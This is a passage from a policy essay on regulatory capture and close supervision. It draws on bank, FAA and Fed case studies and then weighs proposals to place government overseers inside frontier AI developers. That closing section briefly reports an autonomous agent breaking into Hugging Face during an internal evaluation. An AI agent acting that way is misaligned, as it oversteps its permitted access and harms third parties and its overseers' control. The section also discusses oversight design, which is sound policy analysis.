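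In their review of the research, Hirtle and Kovner conclude that more intensive bank supervision reduces risk-taking. They find less agreement about whether it also reduces lending. If it does, it harms the customers banks turn away, and comparing bank earnings does not measure that harm.

### Why accidents are harder to study than loans

Muehlenbachs and colleagues had a good way of measuring the effect of an extra inspector on an oil platform, but they could not tell whether extra inspectors prevented accidents. An oil platform can go for years without a serious accident even if it is unsafe, whereas a bank reports its bad loans every quarter.

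Inspectors reach the platforms by helicopter. Sometimes strong winds ground flights to one part of a district after the day's inspections have been planned, and the inspectors assigned there join colleagues on flights elsewhere. A platform in calm weather may therefore get two or three inspectors instead of one. The economists used wind readings from five buoys to identify the changes in team size caused by the weather. The 2,008 inspections they studied took place in one large district off Texas between October 2003 and September 2010.

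The clearest result was for the most severe penalty, an order to stop all production until the operator fixes the fault. The average inspection led to 0.03 such orders, and an extra inspector added about 0.25. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02 to nearly 0.5, so the direction is more certain than the size. A shutdown can cost a large platform more than $900,000 a day, so operators have reason to plead with inspectors, who may themselves have reason to hesitate. The economists suggest that a larger team may find it easier to resist such pressure, as well as having more people to look for faults.

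The estimated effect on accidents is too noisy to use. It implies that one more inspector prevented about 0.15 incidents per platform over the next six months, which is impossible because the average platform had only 0.055 to prevent. The estimate was also not statistically significant, but that does not show that inspections fail to improve safety.

Fatal airline accidents are much rarer. No accident at a US passenger airline killed more than one passenger between February 2009 and January 2025. Suppose an industry averages one fatal accident every two years, and a new form of oversight halves the rate. The expected number of accidents in a decade would fall from five to two or three. But even if the oversight had no effect, about one decade in eight would have two or fewer accidents. Researchers would need several decades of data to be confident, and aircraft, training and air traffic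 control would also change over that time.

There is also no comparison group, because every scheduled US airline has principal inspectors. Fatal accident data therefore cannot show whether assigning inspectors to airlines makes flying safer. The airline evidence is weaker and comes mainly from accident investigations and audits. Investigators can establish that the FAA failed to monitor ValuJet's contractors, but not how many crashes inspectors have prevented at other airlines. The Inspector General's audits of United and American counted missed inspections and badly explained faults. Those are reasonable warning signs, but nobody has measured how much each adds to the risk of a crash.

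Researchers could learn more from less serious events that happen often enough to count. They would have to choose the events carefully, because more inspectors find more faults, which can make an airline's record look worse while its aircraft become safer. Engine shutdowns in flight might be a better measure than inspection findings, since airlines must report them whether or not an inspector is watching. The vacancies at United resemble the resignations at Little Rock on a smaller scale. A researcher could compare less serious events at United with those at airlines whose FAA offices kept their staff, provided the inspectors did not leave because of something at the airline.

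### Attention or residence

Most of these studies measure how much attention a firm receives, regardless of where its supervisors work. The Fed's time records, for example, do not separate hours spent at the supervised bank from hours spent at a Reserve Bank. Research on office closures comes closest to testing whether location matters.

Gopalan, Kalda and Manela found in *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage* that after the OCC closed a field office, the banks it had supervised paid out more cash to shareholders, borrowed more relative to their capital and lent more than similar banks at the same time and place. The comparison with nearby banks matters because the OCC may have closed offices where the local economy was weak. In their 2017 summary of the work, *Does Local Supervision Affect Banks' Risk Taking?*, they report stronger effects where the closure lengthened the drive between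 the bank and its supervisors. They argue that distance makes it harder to collect soft information, meaning impressions and judgements that do not appear in a bank's accounts, and that the benefits of local supervision outweigh any conflicts of interest it brings.

In *The Effects of Regulatory Office Closures on Bank Behavior*, Lim, Hagendorff and Armitage also found that banks lent more and took more risk after an office closed. Those banks had larger loan losses and failed more often in 2008 and 2009. Nearby supervisors seem to have made banks set aside money for bad loans sooner and limit large payouts. They also gave advice that improved banks' returns for the risk they took, so some banks may have lost that benefit when the office closed.

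However, examiners with a longer drive may also visit less often or spend part of the day on the road, and when a field office closes, the bank may be reassigned to staff who do not know it. The driving-time result could therefore mean that being nearby is valuable in itself, or only that travel uses up examiners' hours. Working from a nearby field office is also different from working inside the bank.

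The supervisory office's move to Dallas brought it closer to institutions in Texas, but Kandrac and Schlusche found that those institutions increased their risky investments about as much as institutions elsewhere in the district. This comparison is rough, but it suggests that being near the office made little difference when almost nobody worked there.

The end of the episode suggests that supervisors who don't know the institutions can also be effective. In early 1986 the other Home Loan Banks agreed to send 250 supervisors and examiners to the district for six weeks. The visitors had no soft information about the institutions, but risky lending stopped rising when they arrived, and many enforcement actions followed. Kandrac and Schlusche suspect that the visitors would have achieved more if they had known the institutions. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on the earlier rise in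 risky lending, because the price of oil collapsed at about the same time and would have discouraged property lending in Texas anyway.

Familiarity may even make inspectors more lenient, which matters for residents because they would see the same people every day. In an earlier version of the offshore study, *The Effect of Inspector Group Size and Familiarity on Enforcement and Deterrence*, Muehlenbachs and colleagues found that inspectors who knew an operator better imposed milder penalties. A related draft by Muehlenbachs and Cohen found that after an inspection office closed, platforms saw less familiar inspectors and received harsher penalties. The abstract of the 2015 revision omits the familiarity result, so that result deserves less weight than the finding on team size. Milder penalties are also not always a sign of weakness, since an inspector who knows the operator may get a fault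 fixed without a penalty.

The evidence therefore supports the view that supervisory attention has an effect, at least at banks. It gives some support to having supervisors within easy reach, but almost none to the claim that they need to be permanently based at the firm. A direct test would compare firms that receive the same number of hours from equally experienced examiners, some based at the firm and others in a government office. The OCC has had large-bank teams in both places, so it may already hold much of the data. For a fair comparison, it would first have to show that it had not put the resident teams in the banks that worried it most.

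## How inspectors come to side with the firm, and what counters it

Muehlenbachs and colleagues found that inspectors imposed milder penalties on operators they knew, but could not determine why. Investigators came closer to an explanation at Southwest Airlines, where FAA inspectors complained about their own office for years and auditors, Congress and the FAA itself took statements from both sides.

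### Southwest's overdue inspections

An airworthiness directive is an FAA order to inspect or repair every aircraft of a certain type. One such directive required airlines to check older Boeing 737s for cracks in the fuselage every 4,500 flights. The FAA issued it after an Aloha Airlines 737 lost a large part of its fuselage in flight in 1988, killing one person. An airline that finds it has missed the check must ground the aircraft immediately, and an FAA inspector who learns of the missed check must make sure it does.

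On 14 March 2007 Southwest discovered that it had missed the check on dozens of aircraft, and the next day it told the FAA's principal maintenance inspector for the airline, who did not ground them. Scovel (2008), then the Department of Transportation's Inspector General, told a House committee in *Actions Needed To Strengthen FAA's Safety Oversight and Use of Partnership Programs* that the aircraft made another 1,451 flights over nine days, carrying about 145,000 passengers. Several of the aircraft landed at airports where mechanics could have done the check. When Southwest inspected all 46, it found cracks in five.

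The principal also encouraged Southwest to use the FAA's voluntary disclosure programme. An airline that reports its own violation this way pays no fine if it stops the violation at once, reports it before the FAA learns of it, and fixes the cause. Southwest stated on its form that it had stopped the violation, which the principal knew was untrue. As a remedy, the airline offered to counsel the staff concerned and hire one more person, and the principal accepted this in April. Within a year Southwest had reported five more breaches of airworthiness directives, including the same missed check on three more aircraft.

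The programme allowed one inspector to accept and close a disclosure without a manager's approval, so the head of the FAA office did not learn how serious this one was. Bobby Boutris, an inspector in the same office, uncovered the problem after he saw a Southwest 737 under repair for a crack while watching night maintenance at Chicago's Midway Airport on 22 March. According to the Los Angeles Times' *FAA accused of looking the other way* (2008), he found that the aircraft had kept carrying passengers while overdue for inspection, and later that his supervisor already knew.

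According to AIN's *AD non-compliance sparks more FAA oversight* (2008), Southwest's executive chairman, Herb Kelleher, told the committee that the original lapse was a mistake by the airline's engineers, who had left one small part of the aircraft out of the inspection instructions. An FAA inspector had then said that the aircraft could keep flying. Kelleher conceded that Southwest should not have flown them.

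The principal admitted to FAA investigators that he had knowingly let unairworthy aircraft carry passengers. He felt that, politically, grounding them "would have negative consequences for the FAA". Scovel mentioned no bribe. The principal seems to have been protecting the FAA from embarrassment, and its interests had come to match the airline's.

The principal's superiors had several warnings. Boutris had questioned how Southwest handled airworthiness directives in 2003, and the principal blocked a fleet-wide review. Every five years the FAA was supposed to examine the airline's system for complying with directives, but it had last done so in 1999. In December 2005 the office manager asked for an outside review of the principal's work. An inspector from another office found that the principal had sent the airline five mild letters when he should have opened enforcement cases. Scovel found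 no sign that the FAA acted on this finding.

The people who complained fared worse than the principal. Soon after one whistleblower spoke up, an anonymous complaint arrived against him. The office manager said he received it from the principal, who attributed it to someone at Southwest. FAA managers kept the whistleblower off oversight for five months while they investigated the complaint, which they never substantiated. They moved the principal to another office without disciplining him. They also moved the office manager, who had asked for several of the reviews, to a job with few responsibilities.

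Boutris and his colleague Douglas Peters took the matter to Congress. In March 2008, four weeks before the hearing, the FAA announced a $10.2 million penalty against Southwest. Boutris had already complained that the agency tightened its oversight only after congressional investigators began asking questions, according to ABC News' *Inspectors*. Southwest settled for $7.5 million a year later.

### Why the problem returned

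In early 2018, when the FAA office had a different principal inspector and manager, the Inspector General's hotline received a new complaint about Southwest. That April, an engine failure on a Southwest flight killed a passenger. The accident had a separate cause, but it helped prompt an audit, which the DOT Office of Inspector General published as *FAA Has Not Effectively Overseen Southwest Airlines' Systems for Managing Safety Risks* (2020). The auditors focused on two problems.

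The first was weight. Pilots need to know how heavy their aircraft is and where the weight sits. Southwest's ground staff counted bags by hand, and a gate agent typed in the totals. Between March 2018 and July 2019, Southwest and the FAA recorded more than 4,000 errors of at least 300 pounds, the largest nearly 7,000 pounds. Southwest argued that errors under 1,500 pounds did not affect safety. The FAA never accepted this reading of "accurate" in its regulations, but it let the airline report only the larger errors. Inspectors accepted these reports as voluntary disclosures even though the violation had not stopped. The principal operations inspector doubted that Southwest had found the cause, but still gave it more time.

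The other problem concerned 88 used aircraft, most of them from foreign airlines. Private representatives authorised to act for the FAA had approved 71 of them on the same day the repair station inspected them, although approval normally takes three to four weeks. Southwest later reviewed the paperwork and found 360 major repairs it had not known about. By October 2019 it had physically inspected 39 of the aircraft, and 24 had repairs that were undocumented, improper or impossible to verify. The FAA let the remaining 49 keep flying because it accepted the airline's own judgement that the risk was low.

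The FAA excused the airline through its disclosure programme in 2007, and through the airline's safety management system ten years later. The auditors found that the FAA had no safeguard to stop its inspectors from accepting that system as a substitute for compliance with other rules.

Southwest told Fox News that it "adamantly" disagreed with what it called unsubstantiated references to its safety culture. It had some reason to object, because those passages rest largely on opinion. Of 46 FAA staff the auditors interviewed, 28 had concerns about the airline's culture. The audit's figures on weight errors and repairs are much harder to dispute.

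Four whistleblowers also went to the U.S. Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency that receives disclosures from federal employees. They alleged that FAA officials had knowingly let Southwest act unsafely with few or no consequences. The FAA's Office of Audit and Evaluation investigated, and the U.S. Department of Transportation (2022) published the results. The investigators confirmed the problems with weight and used aircraft, and found that the FAA had misused another voluntary programme, in which individual employees report mistakes in exchange for leniency.

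A committee of airline, union and FAA representatives decides which employee reports qualify for that leniency. At Southwest it accepted reports about a wingtip that struck the runway in Connecticut and an aircraft that ran off the end of a runway in Burbank, without waiting for the accident investigations. Several people said that the airline and union members sometimes held back difficult cases until a more lenient FAA representative was available.

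However, the investigators found no specific evidence that Southwest gave mechanics more work than they could finish, and they could not establish that the FAA had systematically helped the airline hide serious events. The Senate Commerce Committee's own whistleblower investigation, published in December 2020, was harsher on the FAA's senior managers, but the FAA had no chance to comment on that report before it came out.

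Replacing managers had left most of the pressure in place, because much of it came from above the local office. Two principal inspectors described a visit during which the head of the FAA's national airline office allegedly apologised to Southwest's executives for his inspectors' "heavy-handed" approach, without first meeting those inspectors. He had helped restructure the local office after the 2008 hearings, which gave him a chance to get to know the airline's leaders. One inspector told the auditors that when Southwest disagreed with the local office, it went straight to headquarters.

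Capture does not fully explain why inspectors side with an airline. The auditors found that the FAA had rushed its inspectors' training on safety management systems and had given them no guidance on judging an airline's risk assessments. An inspector without guidance may accept an airline's assessment because they have nothing better to go on, and from outside this would look the same as capture. Southwest also largely corrected its weight problem. After the 2020 audit, its error rate fell below 0.5 percent and stayed there, and the Inspector General's staff checked the data themselves. The FAA had proposed a penalty of $3.92 million, but collected $200,000 and deferred the rest because the airline had made the corrections.

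### The New York Fed at Goldman Sachs

The same questions arose about the Federal Reserve's bank examiners. In 2009 William Dudley, the new president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, why its supervisors had not done more before the financial crisis. Beim and a few of the bank's staff interviewed about two dozen people. Interviewees described an institution that prized consensus, where people stopped raising objections after their seniors had dismissed their concerns a few times. Beim wrote of regulatory capture, and one interviewee reported seeing it set in within three weeks of starting the job. Some supervisors thought being friendly got them more information from banks, although the Fed could legally demand it.

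The New York Fed reorganised its teams and hired outside specialists, including Carmen Segarra, a lawyer who joined the team at Goldman Sachs in late 2011 to examine its legal and compliance work. She concluded that the firm had no company-wide policy on conflicts of interest that met the Fed's guidance. Her superiors disagreed and pressed her to change the finding. The Fed dismissed her in May 2012, after about seven months. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations, and the news organisation ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published excerpts in September 2014.

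The most revealing excerpts concern a deal in which the Spanish bank Santander paid Goldman to hold some shares in its Brazilian subsidiary for a while, which helped Santander meet a capital requirement. Michael Silva, the head of the Fed's team at Goldman, told colleagues the deal was legal but shady, and he wanted to challenge the firm about it. But when the team met Goldman's executives, the examiners asked only a few mild questions. Afterwards one examiner worried that even these might discourage Goldman from disclosing such deals in future.

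The New York Fed categorically rejected the allegations about the integrity of its supervision and said it had dismissed Segarra for her performance. Goldman said it did have a way of dealing with conflicts of interest. A federal judge threw out Segarra's lawsuit in 2014, largely because the guidance she relied on was not a binding rule. The court therefore did not decide who was right about Goldman.

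Segarra's dismissal proves little, since a team leader may have good reason to overrule a new examiner. The journalists also chose a few minutes from 46 hours of tape. The conversations about Santander are better evidence, because the examiners were discussing how to treat the bank rather than the dispute about Segarra. Dudley told a Senate hearing that November that he thought of a supervisor more as a fire warden than as a police officer on the beat. That describes much of the job fairly well, though supervisors must sometimes impose restrictions, as a warden must sometimes close a building.

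### What pulls an inspector towards the firm

Familiarity is the most obvious influence, and it can involve closer ties than office friendships. In 2020 a whistleblower reported that Southwest's acting principal maintenance inspector was married to the maintenance director of a company that did heavy repairs for the airline. The inspector had also worked at the FAA under the man who was now Southwest's maintenance director. The FAA removed the inspector after the complaint. No one proved that these ties changed a decision, but they made other inspectors in the office trust their leaders less.

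Inspectors also need the firm's goodwill. The Fed examiner's worry about discouraging Goldman was sensible, because supervisors hear about some problems only if a firm volunteers them. The FAA's disclosure programmes made this dependence official. At Southwest, a former FAA member of the committee that judged employees' reports said that meetings usually had two or three people from the FAA and nine or ten from the airline. FAA representatives admitted that they often gave way.

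Some inspectors hope to work for the firm later. In 2006 an FAA inspector who reported to Southwest's principal maintenance inspector left the agency, and two weeks later he was a manager at the airline. He ran its compliance with airworthiness directives and its voluntary disclosures, and was its liaison with the FAA. So when the missed inspections came to light the next year, the principal's former subordinate was in charge of the airline's disclosures.

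Inspectors' behaviour depends partly on what their managers reward. Three months after the hearing, Scovel (2008), in *Review of FAA's Safety Oversight of Airlines*, argued that the FAA had fostered a culture that treated airlines, not passengers, as its main customers. In 2003 the agency had started a customer service initiative for the people and companies that ask it for certificates and other services. A junior inspector could reasonably conclude that a complaint from an airline would count against him, and the transfers of 2007 would have confirmed this.

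Outsiders cannot see an inspector becoming lenient, because the FAA keeps airlines' voluntary reports confidential, much as bank supervisors do with their findings. Beim's report stayed inside the New York Fed until the commission that investigated the financial crisis published it in 2011, and the public heard the Goldman meetings only because an examiner secretly recorded them.

### Rotation, and the knowledge it costs

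Scovel recommended in 2008 that the FAA rotate its supervisory inspectors periodically. The agency refused, and a House bill that would have limited principal maintenance inspectors to five years with one airline never became law. Meanwhile, the Secretary of Transportation had appointed five outside experts to review the FAA's approach to safety. Two of them, Stimpson and McCabe (2008), explained in *Managing Risks in Civil Aviation* that the group opposed mandatory rotation because detailed knowledge of one airline takes years to build. They thought the FAA could control the risk of capture by sending experienced managers from other offices to review any team whose managers had stayed together for more than three years.

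This proposal keeps the inspector's knowledge, but outside reviews had already failed at Southwest. Between 2005 and 2007 the FAA repeatedly examined the office overseeing the airline, and several reviewers correctly identified the problem. However, the reviewers came from the same FAA region as the office, and the regional managers who received their findings did little with them. Outside reviews therefore need to go to someone who is required to act on them.

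Evidence from other kinds of inspection gives some support to rotating inspectors. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at factories that supply large companies. Audit teams reported fewer violations when a member had audited the factory before. Improvements at the factory since the earlier visit would not explain this, because a new auditor would also have found fewer violations. Teams with less experience or training also reported fewer violations, so replacing a veteran with a novice could cancel the gain from rotation.

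Rotation may also improve the work of the person who is about to leave. Chinese accounting firms must periodically change the partner in charge of each client's audit. Clive Lennox, Xi Wu and Tianyu Zhang reported in 2014 that auditors at these firms made more corrections to clients' accounts in the departing partner's last year, as well as in the new partner's first. Departing partners probably expect their successors to look through the files. A principal inspector who knew that a stranger would inherit the Southwest file in six months might have thought harder before closing the 2007 disclosure.

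That benefit depends on a fixed date known in advance. The FAA office overseeing Southwest had high turnover but no such date. The U.S. Department of Transportation counted 16 changes in the office's management team between June 2019 and April 2022, and the office was about to get its fourth principal maintenance inspector since 2019. Whistleblowers believed that much of this turnover came from Southwest's attempts to influence the office. If so, the airline could wait out or push out an inspector it disliked. The OCC's five-year limit for examiners in charge doesn't have this weakness, because the bank cannot bring the date forward.

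### Cooling-off periods and the revolving door

Scovel's other proposal on personnel was a cooling-off period, and the FAA adopted one in 2011 as section 119.73 of its regulations. A former inspector may not represent an airline before the FAA for two years after leaving the agency if he or she was directly responsible for inspecting that airline in the last two years of government service. The same ban applies to those who supervised such inspectors. The ban covers any written or spoken communication with the FAA on the airline's behalf, even on matters the former inspector never worked on.

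The rule would have kept Southwest's new compliance manager from acting as its liaison with his old colleagues, but it would not have stopped the airline from hiring him. An inspector may still join the airline he oversaw the week after he leaves the FAA, and he may tell others there which arguments the principal finds persuasive. The rule also does not cover former officials who had no direct responsibility for the airline. A former FAA official ran the company that Southwest hired to approve its used aircraft, and Southwest's maintenance director had been an FAA regional manager in another part of the country. Nobody appears to have measured whether the rule has made inspectors stricter.

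Banking has a tougher rule. For one year after leaving a federal agency, a senior examiner may not take paid work from the bank he or she examined. Congress passed it in 2004, after the OCC's examiner in charge of Riggs Bank in Washington took a job there. It too has gaps. In 2014 Goldman Sachs hired Rohit Bansal, a former New York Fed examiner who had overseen one of Goldman's clients but not Goldman itself. Bansal obtained confidential Fed documents from a former colleague and used them in his work for that client. Goldman dismissed him and later paid $50 million to New York State's financial regulator and about $36 million to the Fed.

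Research on American bank regulators gives some evidence against the idea that inspectors go easy on future employers. David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi studied the published career histories of a large number of these regulators in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014), and found that more of them left for banks when enforcement was intense. If banks hired examiners as a reward for leniency, more should leave when enforcement is weak. The economists concluded that the pattern better fits a "schooling" explanation, in which banks pay for people who understand complicated rules, so examiners have a reason to learn and enforce them.

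Sophie Shive and Margaret Forster found something similar. After financial firms hired former regulators, measures of the firms' risk fell, and there was little sign that the jobs were repayment for favours. A bank might well hire an examiner to fix the problems examiners keep complaining about.

By contrast, Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann reported in 2018 that US patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them, and that those patents appeared to be of lower quality. The results may differ because a patent examiner decides most applications with little interference, whereas a penalty against a bank usually passes through several people and at least one lawyer. If so, the prospect of a job at the firm influences inspectors most where one official can grant a favour alone, as Southwest's principal inspector could when he accepted a disclosure.

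A long cooling-off period would also make it harder for an agency to recruit the people it most needs, because it limits where they can work next. Lucca and his colleagues found that regulators, especially the better educated, were leaving sooner than they used to.

### Who chooses the inspector, and who pays

The strongest evidence on any remedy comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where each industrial plant had to choose and pay a private auditor to measure its pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 plants that Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran with the state's environmental regulator. Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that about 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke. Independent technicians who measured the same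 chimneys found that 59 percent did.

For roughly half the plants, chosen at random, the economists changed the rules so that the regulator assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool. Technicians repeated some of the measurements without warning, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate. Auditors under the new rules were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants reduced their pollution in response.

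Because the economists made all these changes together, their separate effects can't be measured. The repeat measurements may account for much of the improvement, since they made it possible to catch a dishonest auditor. The factory study by Short and colleagues gives some evidence, though limited, that the source of payment matters too. Auditors there reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit than when the buyer did.

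Government supervision avoids the worst feature of the old Gujarat system because airlines and banks don't appoint their inspectors, but firms can still sometimes influence who oversees them. The Southwest committee that held a hard case until a lenient FAA representative was available had in effect chosen its inspector. An agency can prevent this by assigning its representatives to cases on a fixed schedule. Banks can legally choose their supervisor by exchanging a national charter for a state one, and restricting that is up to Congress.

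Random assignment also doesn't suit every part of an inspector's work. In a second Gujarat experiment, published in 2018, the same economists doubled the number of government inspections at some plants and assigned the extra visits at random. Pollution barely fell. Inspectors were much better at finding the worst polluters when they chose where to go themselves. Random choice makes favouritism difficult, but it makes no use of what inspectors know. An agency would do better to randomise which inspectors go and largely let them decide where to look.

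### Comparisons, second reviewers and whistleblowers

The FAA ran what amounts to a horizontal examination in the spring of 2008. After the Southwest case embarrassed it, the agency ordered every airline's inspectors to check a sample of ten airworthiness directives, and later a tenth of those applying to the airline's fleet. Problems soon appeared in American Airlines' MD-80s. Facing enforcement action, American grounded more than 300 aircraft and cancelled 3,100 flights in four days, according to Stimpson and McCabe.

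The FAA's office at American had apparently not pressed the airline on the issue before headquarters ordered the same check at every airline. The agency's action disrupted travel for more than 250,000 passengers, and many people thought it had overreacted, days after Congress had accused it of being too friendly to airlines. Routine comparisons would probably have found the fault earlier, when American could have corrected it a few aircraft at a time.

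In 2005 the Inspector General's staff found that the FAA office overseeing United had left 42 percent of its planned inspections undone, and the office overseeing US Airways only 15 percent. But all 130 inspections that the US Airways office skipped were in areas its own inspectors had marked as risky.

Scovel wanted a second official to review each disclosure before the FAA accepted and closed it. But a second reviewer adds little if they answer to the same superiors and hear from the same airline executives. The review would have been a real obstacle in 2007, when the principal acted alone, but a weaker one in 2018, when senior managers knew about the weight errors and the used aircraft and approved of letting Southwest carry on. In one later case, FAA officials overrode the manager of the employee-report programme to accept a report from pilots who had knowingly flown with faulty flight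 controls.

Reviewers from another agency seem to do better. In the US, federal and state officials often take turns examining state-chartered banks, on a fixed schedule that neither the bank nor the examiners choose. *Inconsistent Regulators*, a 2014 study of this arrangement by Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, found that federal examiners lowered a bank's rating about twice as often as state examiners did. The state examiners gave more weight to the local economy and sometimes had fewer resources. The study found no support for the theory that they were lenient in the hope of jobs at the banks. Even so, whatever the examiners' motive, a bank examined only by the state gets a more lenient rating than it would from federal examiners.

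A reviewer also needs to know why the first official decided as he did. GAO's 2019 report on the OCC assessed the agency's defences against capture but did not try to establish whether any examiner had been captured. The OCC already had rotation and ethics rules, but GAO found gaps in its records of how examiners reached their conclusions and in its checks for conflicts of interest. Better records take few resources to keep and would have helped at Southwest. Nobody at the FAA obtained the identification numbers of the overdue aircraft until eight months after the disclosure, so a reviewer could not have checked the principal's decision against the facts.

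Whistleblowers did more than any other safeguard to expose what happened at Southwest, in 2007 and again in 2018. Those who came forward in 2007 suffered badly for it, and an inspector at Northwest Airlines had a similar experience. He warned in 2005 that the airline had not properly trained the replacements for its striking mechanics. Northwest complained about him, and FAA managers confined him to office duties. The agency told him that his concerns lacked merit, although its own second review had confirmed some of them.

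Scovel therefore recommended an independent office, reporting to the head of the FAA, to investigate what inspectors disclose. The agency only partly agreed at first, but Congress required such an office by law in 2012. The office, now called the Office of Audit and Evaluation, investigated the later Southwest complaints. In October 2019, on the day the auditors briefed the FAA about the 88 used aircraft, the office's director wrote to the FAA Administrator to ask for immediate action, including possibly suspending the aircraft's airworthiness certificates. The FAA did not accept the recommendation and asked Southwest for more risk assessments.

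An independent office can get a warning to the top of an agency, but someone there still has to act on it. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation, whistleblowers at the Southwest office were still raising concerns in 2022 at a higher rate than those at any other major airline's office. The Southwest office may have remained the worst of them, or its inspectors may have learned after 2008 that going outside the office sometimes works.

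## Proposals to place overseers inside frontier AI developers

Close supervision of a single firm is expensive, and the supervisors may come to side with the firm. Governments accept both drawbacks for large banks, airlines and nuclear plants. The case for doing the same at frontier AI developers is that there are few of them, they change fast, nobody has settled how to measure their safety, and some of the worst risks arise before a product reaches the public.

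### How well the premises hold

The number of companies is small, perhaps three to six in the United States compared with 54 nuclear power plants, but it could grow. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would cover companies that have trained a model with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. ARI concedes that computing power is an imperfect measure, because better algorithms may let later models match today's best with less of it. Regulators would eventually have to lower the threshold to avoid missing dangerous models, and they might then have too many companies to give each its own team.

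Wills prefers supervision to fixed rules mainly because AI changes so fast that the rules would soon be out of date. Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, notes that a week after OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra surprised its new users, the company revealed that it was already using a better model internally on famous unsolved problems in mathematics. An overseer inside the company could have told the government sooner, but that would have helped only if somebody acted on the information. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors took months to lower a rating, while its depositors left within two days. Overseers in a fast-moving industry need the power to act quickly as well as good access, and their knowledge of a company goes out of date sooner.

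Nuclear analysts can estimate the yearly chance of core damage, but AI has no equivalent measure. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy observe in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that models reach top scores on the standard tests, that the uncertainty in results goes unreported, and that a certificate means little for a system that later changes. Supporters of supervision reply that these problems make flexible judgement more valuable. A company can also tune its behaviour to a predictable test, which is harder if the supervisor may ask for anything.

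An examiner without a standard for measuring risk can collect evidence but will struggle to show that a company has misjudged a risk. FAA inspectors at Southwest had no guidance on how to judge the airline's risk assessments and often accepted them. The lack of measurements for AI risk is therefore a good reason to give overseers wide access, but a weaker reason to let them order changes.

The strongest premise is that danger can arise before release. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal evaluation that used an unreleased model. To obtain some information about this stage, ARI would have developers file confidential quarterly figures on how much of their research AI systems do and how often humans review the results, and report any material change within four business days. But the company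 would decide what counts as material, the same weakness LawAI found in Europe's incident reports.

### Public servants as supervisors

Wills would have a legislature forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision. Public servants would start by asking the company for regular reports on its work, safety measures and test results, and would ask for more when something worried them. At first they would mostly spread good safety practice from one developer to another. If they later found serious risks, they could delay a release, require changes to a model or, in extreme cases, revoke the company's licence. They could also stagger releases so that institutions the public depends on had time to prepare. Wills does not say in the essay who would pay for the supervision.

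Even the gentle first stage could cause trouble, since one company's safety practice may reveal something about its unreleased models to a competitor.

Dedicated continuous supervision is a version of Wills's proposal that describes the daily work in more detail. The government would assign a team to each developer, probably funded by fees from the developers, much as banks' fees fund the OCC. The team would see the evidence that the company's own safety staff rely on, including the written reasoning a model produces before it answers, logs of its output with customers' identities removed, and versions of the model that do not refuse harmful requests. Supervisors might occasionally need the training data, to check for tampering, for instance, but would rarely need the training algorithms, which are among a company's most valuable secrets. The team's routine would resemble that of bank examiners,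 with occasional deeper investigations. For example, the team could try to reproduce a surprisingly good result on a safety test.

This version does not require residence. Supervisors can read most of the evidence remotely, as bank examiners can. They would need to be at the company only for direct work on a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), so that no second copy existed elsewhere. The research on banks fits this view. But FAA inspectors had trouble seeing United's safety records, which suggests that remote supervisors of an AI developer would need a legal right to open the company's systems directly.

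ARI also wants government examiners. Some would test models, while a standing team like those the Fed assigns to the largest banks would examine each company's safety practices. Both are needed because a test might show that a model had crossed a danger threshold without anyone at the company responding, and an examination might show that nobody had run the test. The examiners would check whether the developer followed its published safety plan and whether the plan met a federal minimum. Senior officials could halt development, internal use or release in an emergency, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.

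A common objection is that the government can't hire good enough people. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, estimates that a high-quality AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year and notes that Congress does not let civil servants earn that much. Britain is a partial counterexample. According to Mint's *AI oversight*, the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models for the government, has more than 100 technical staff, some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and many of them took a pay cut. Its budget is about £66 million a year. The equivalent American agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department, gets $10 million.

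Wills expects decision-making authority to attract talented people, and ARI suggests using the special hiring and pay rules of a national laboratory. The British example suggests that a government willing to spend money can recruit testers. It is weaker evidence that a government can recruit supervisors, who would do less research and spend more time reading minutes and asking managers difficult questions.

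Officials inside private companies could also become a means of political control. Leicht thinks the arrangement is too intrusive for government to carry out directly, and compares it with the Chinese Communist Party's presence in much of Chinese industry. American banks and nuclear plants have had resident officials for decades without coming under political control, but those officials worked for agencies with some independence from the White House. Thomas points out that the president can now remove the leaders of independent agencies at will. An administration with access to a developer's internal messages could use them against a critic, or press the company to change what its models tell users about politics. ARI's deadlines and court review would restrain formal orders but would do little about informal pressure from an official.

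Giving overseers access also increases the security risk. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a body with early access to every frontier model would become one of the world's most valuable espionage targets. Having officials work on the company's premises protects the weights, but they still leave with what they learn, such as how a model finds flaws in software. Nguyen and colleagues propose sorting findings from the start into public ratings, confidential reports for the developer and classified details. This would limit how many people know the most dangerous information, though some supervisors would still need to know it.

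Wills's last worry is that legislators might add privacy, discrimination and other concerns to the supervisor's remit until the team had little time for catastrophic risks. Supporters of dedicated supervision would send those matters to other regulators. Nguyen and colleagues disagree, because they think the public would not trust a body that ignored jobs, privacy and inequality. Separate agencies seem better, since an examiner who understands tests for biological weapons has no special competence in hiring bias. ARI's plan would write five areas of risk into law, including cyberattacks and loss of control, and let regulators add to the list but not shorten it. The law would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

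### Outside evaluators with a line to the government

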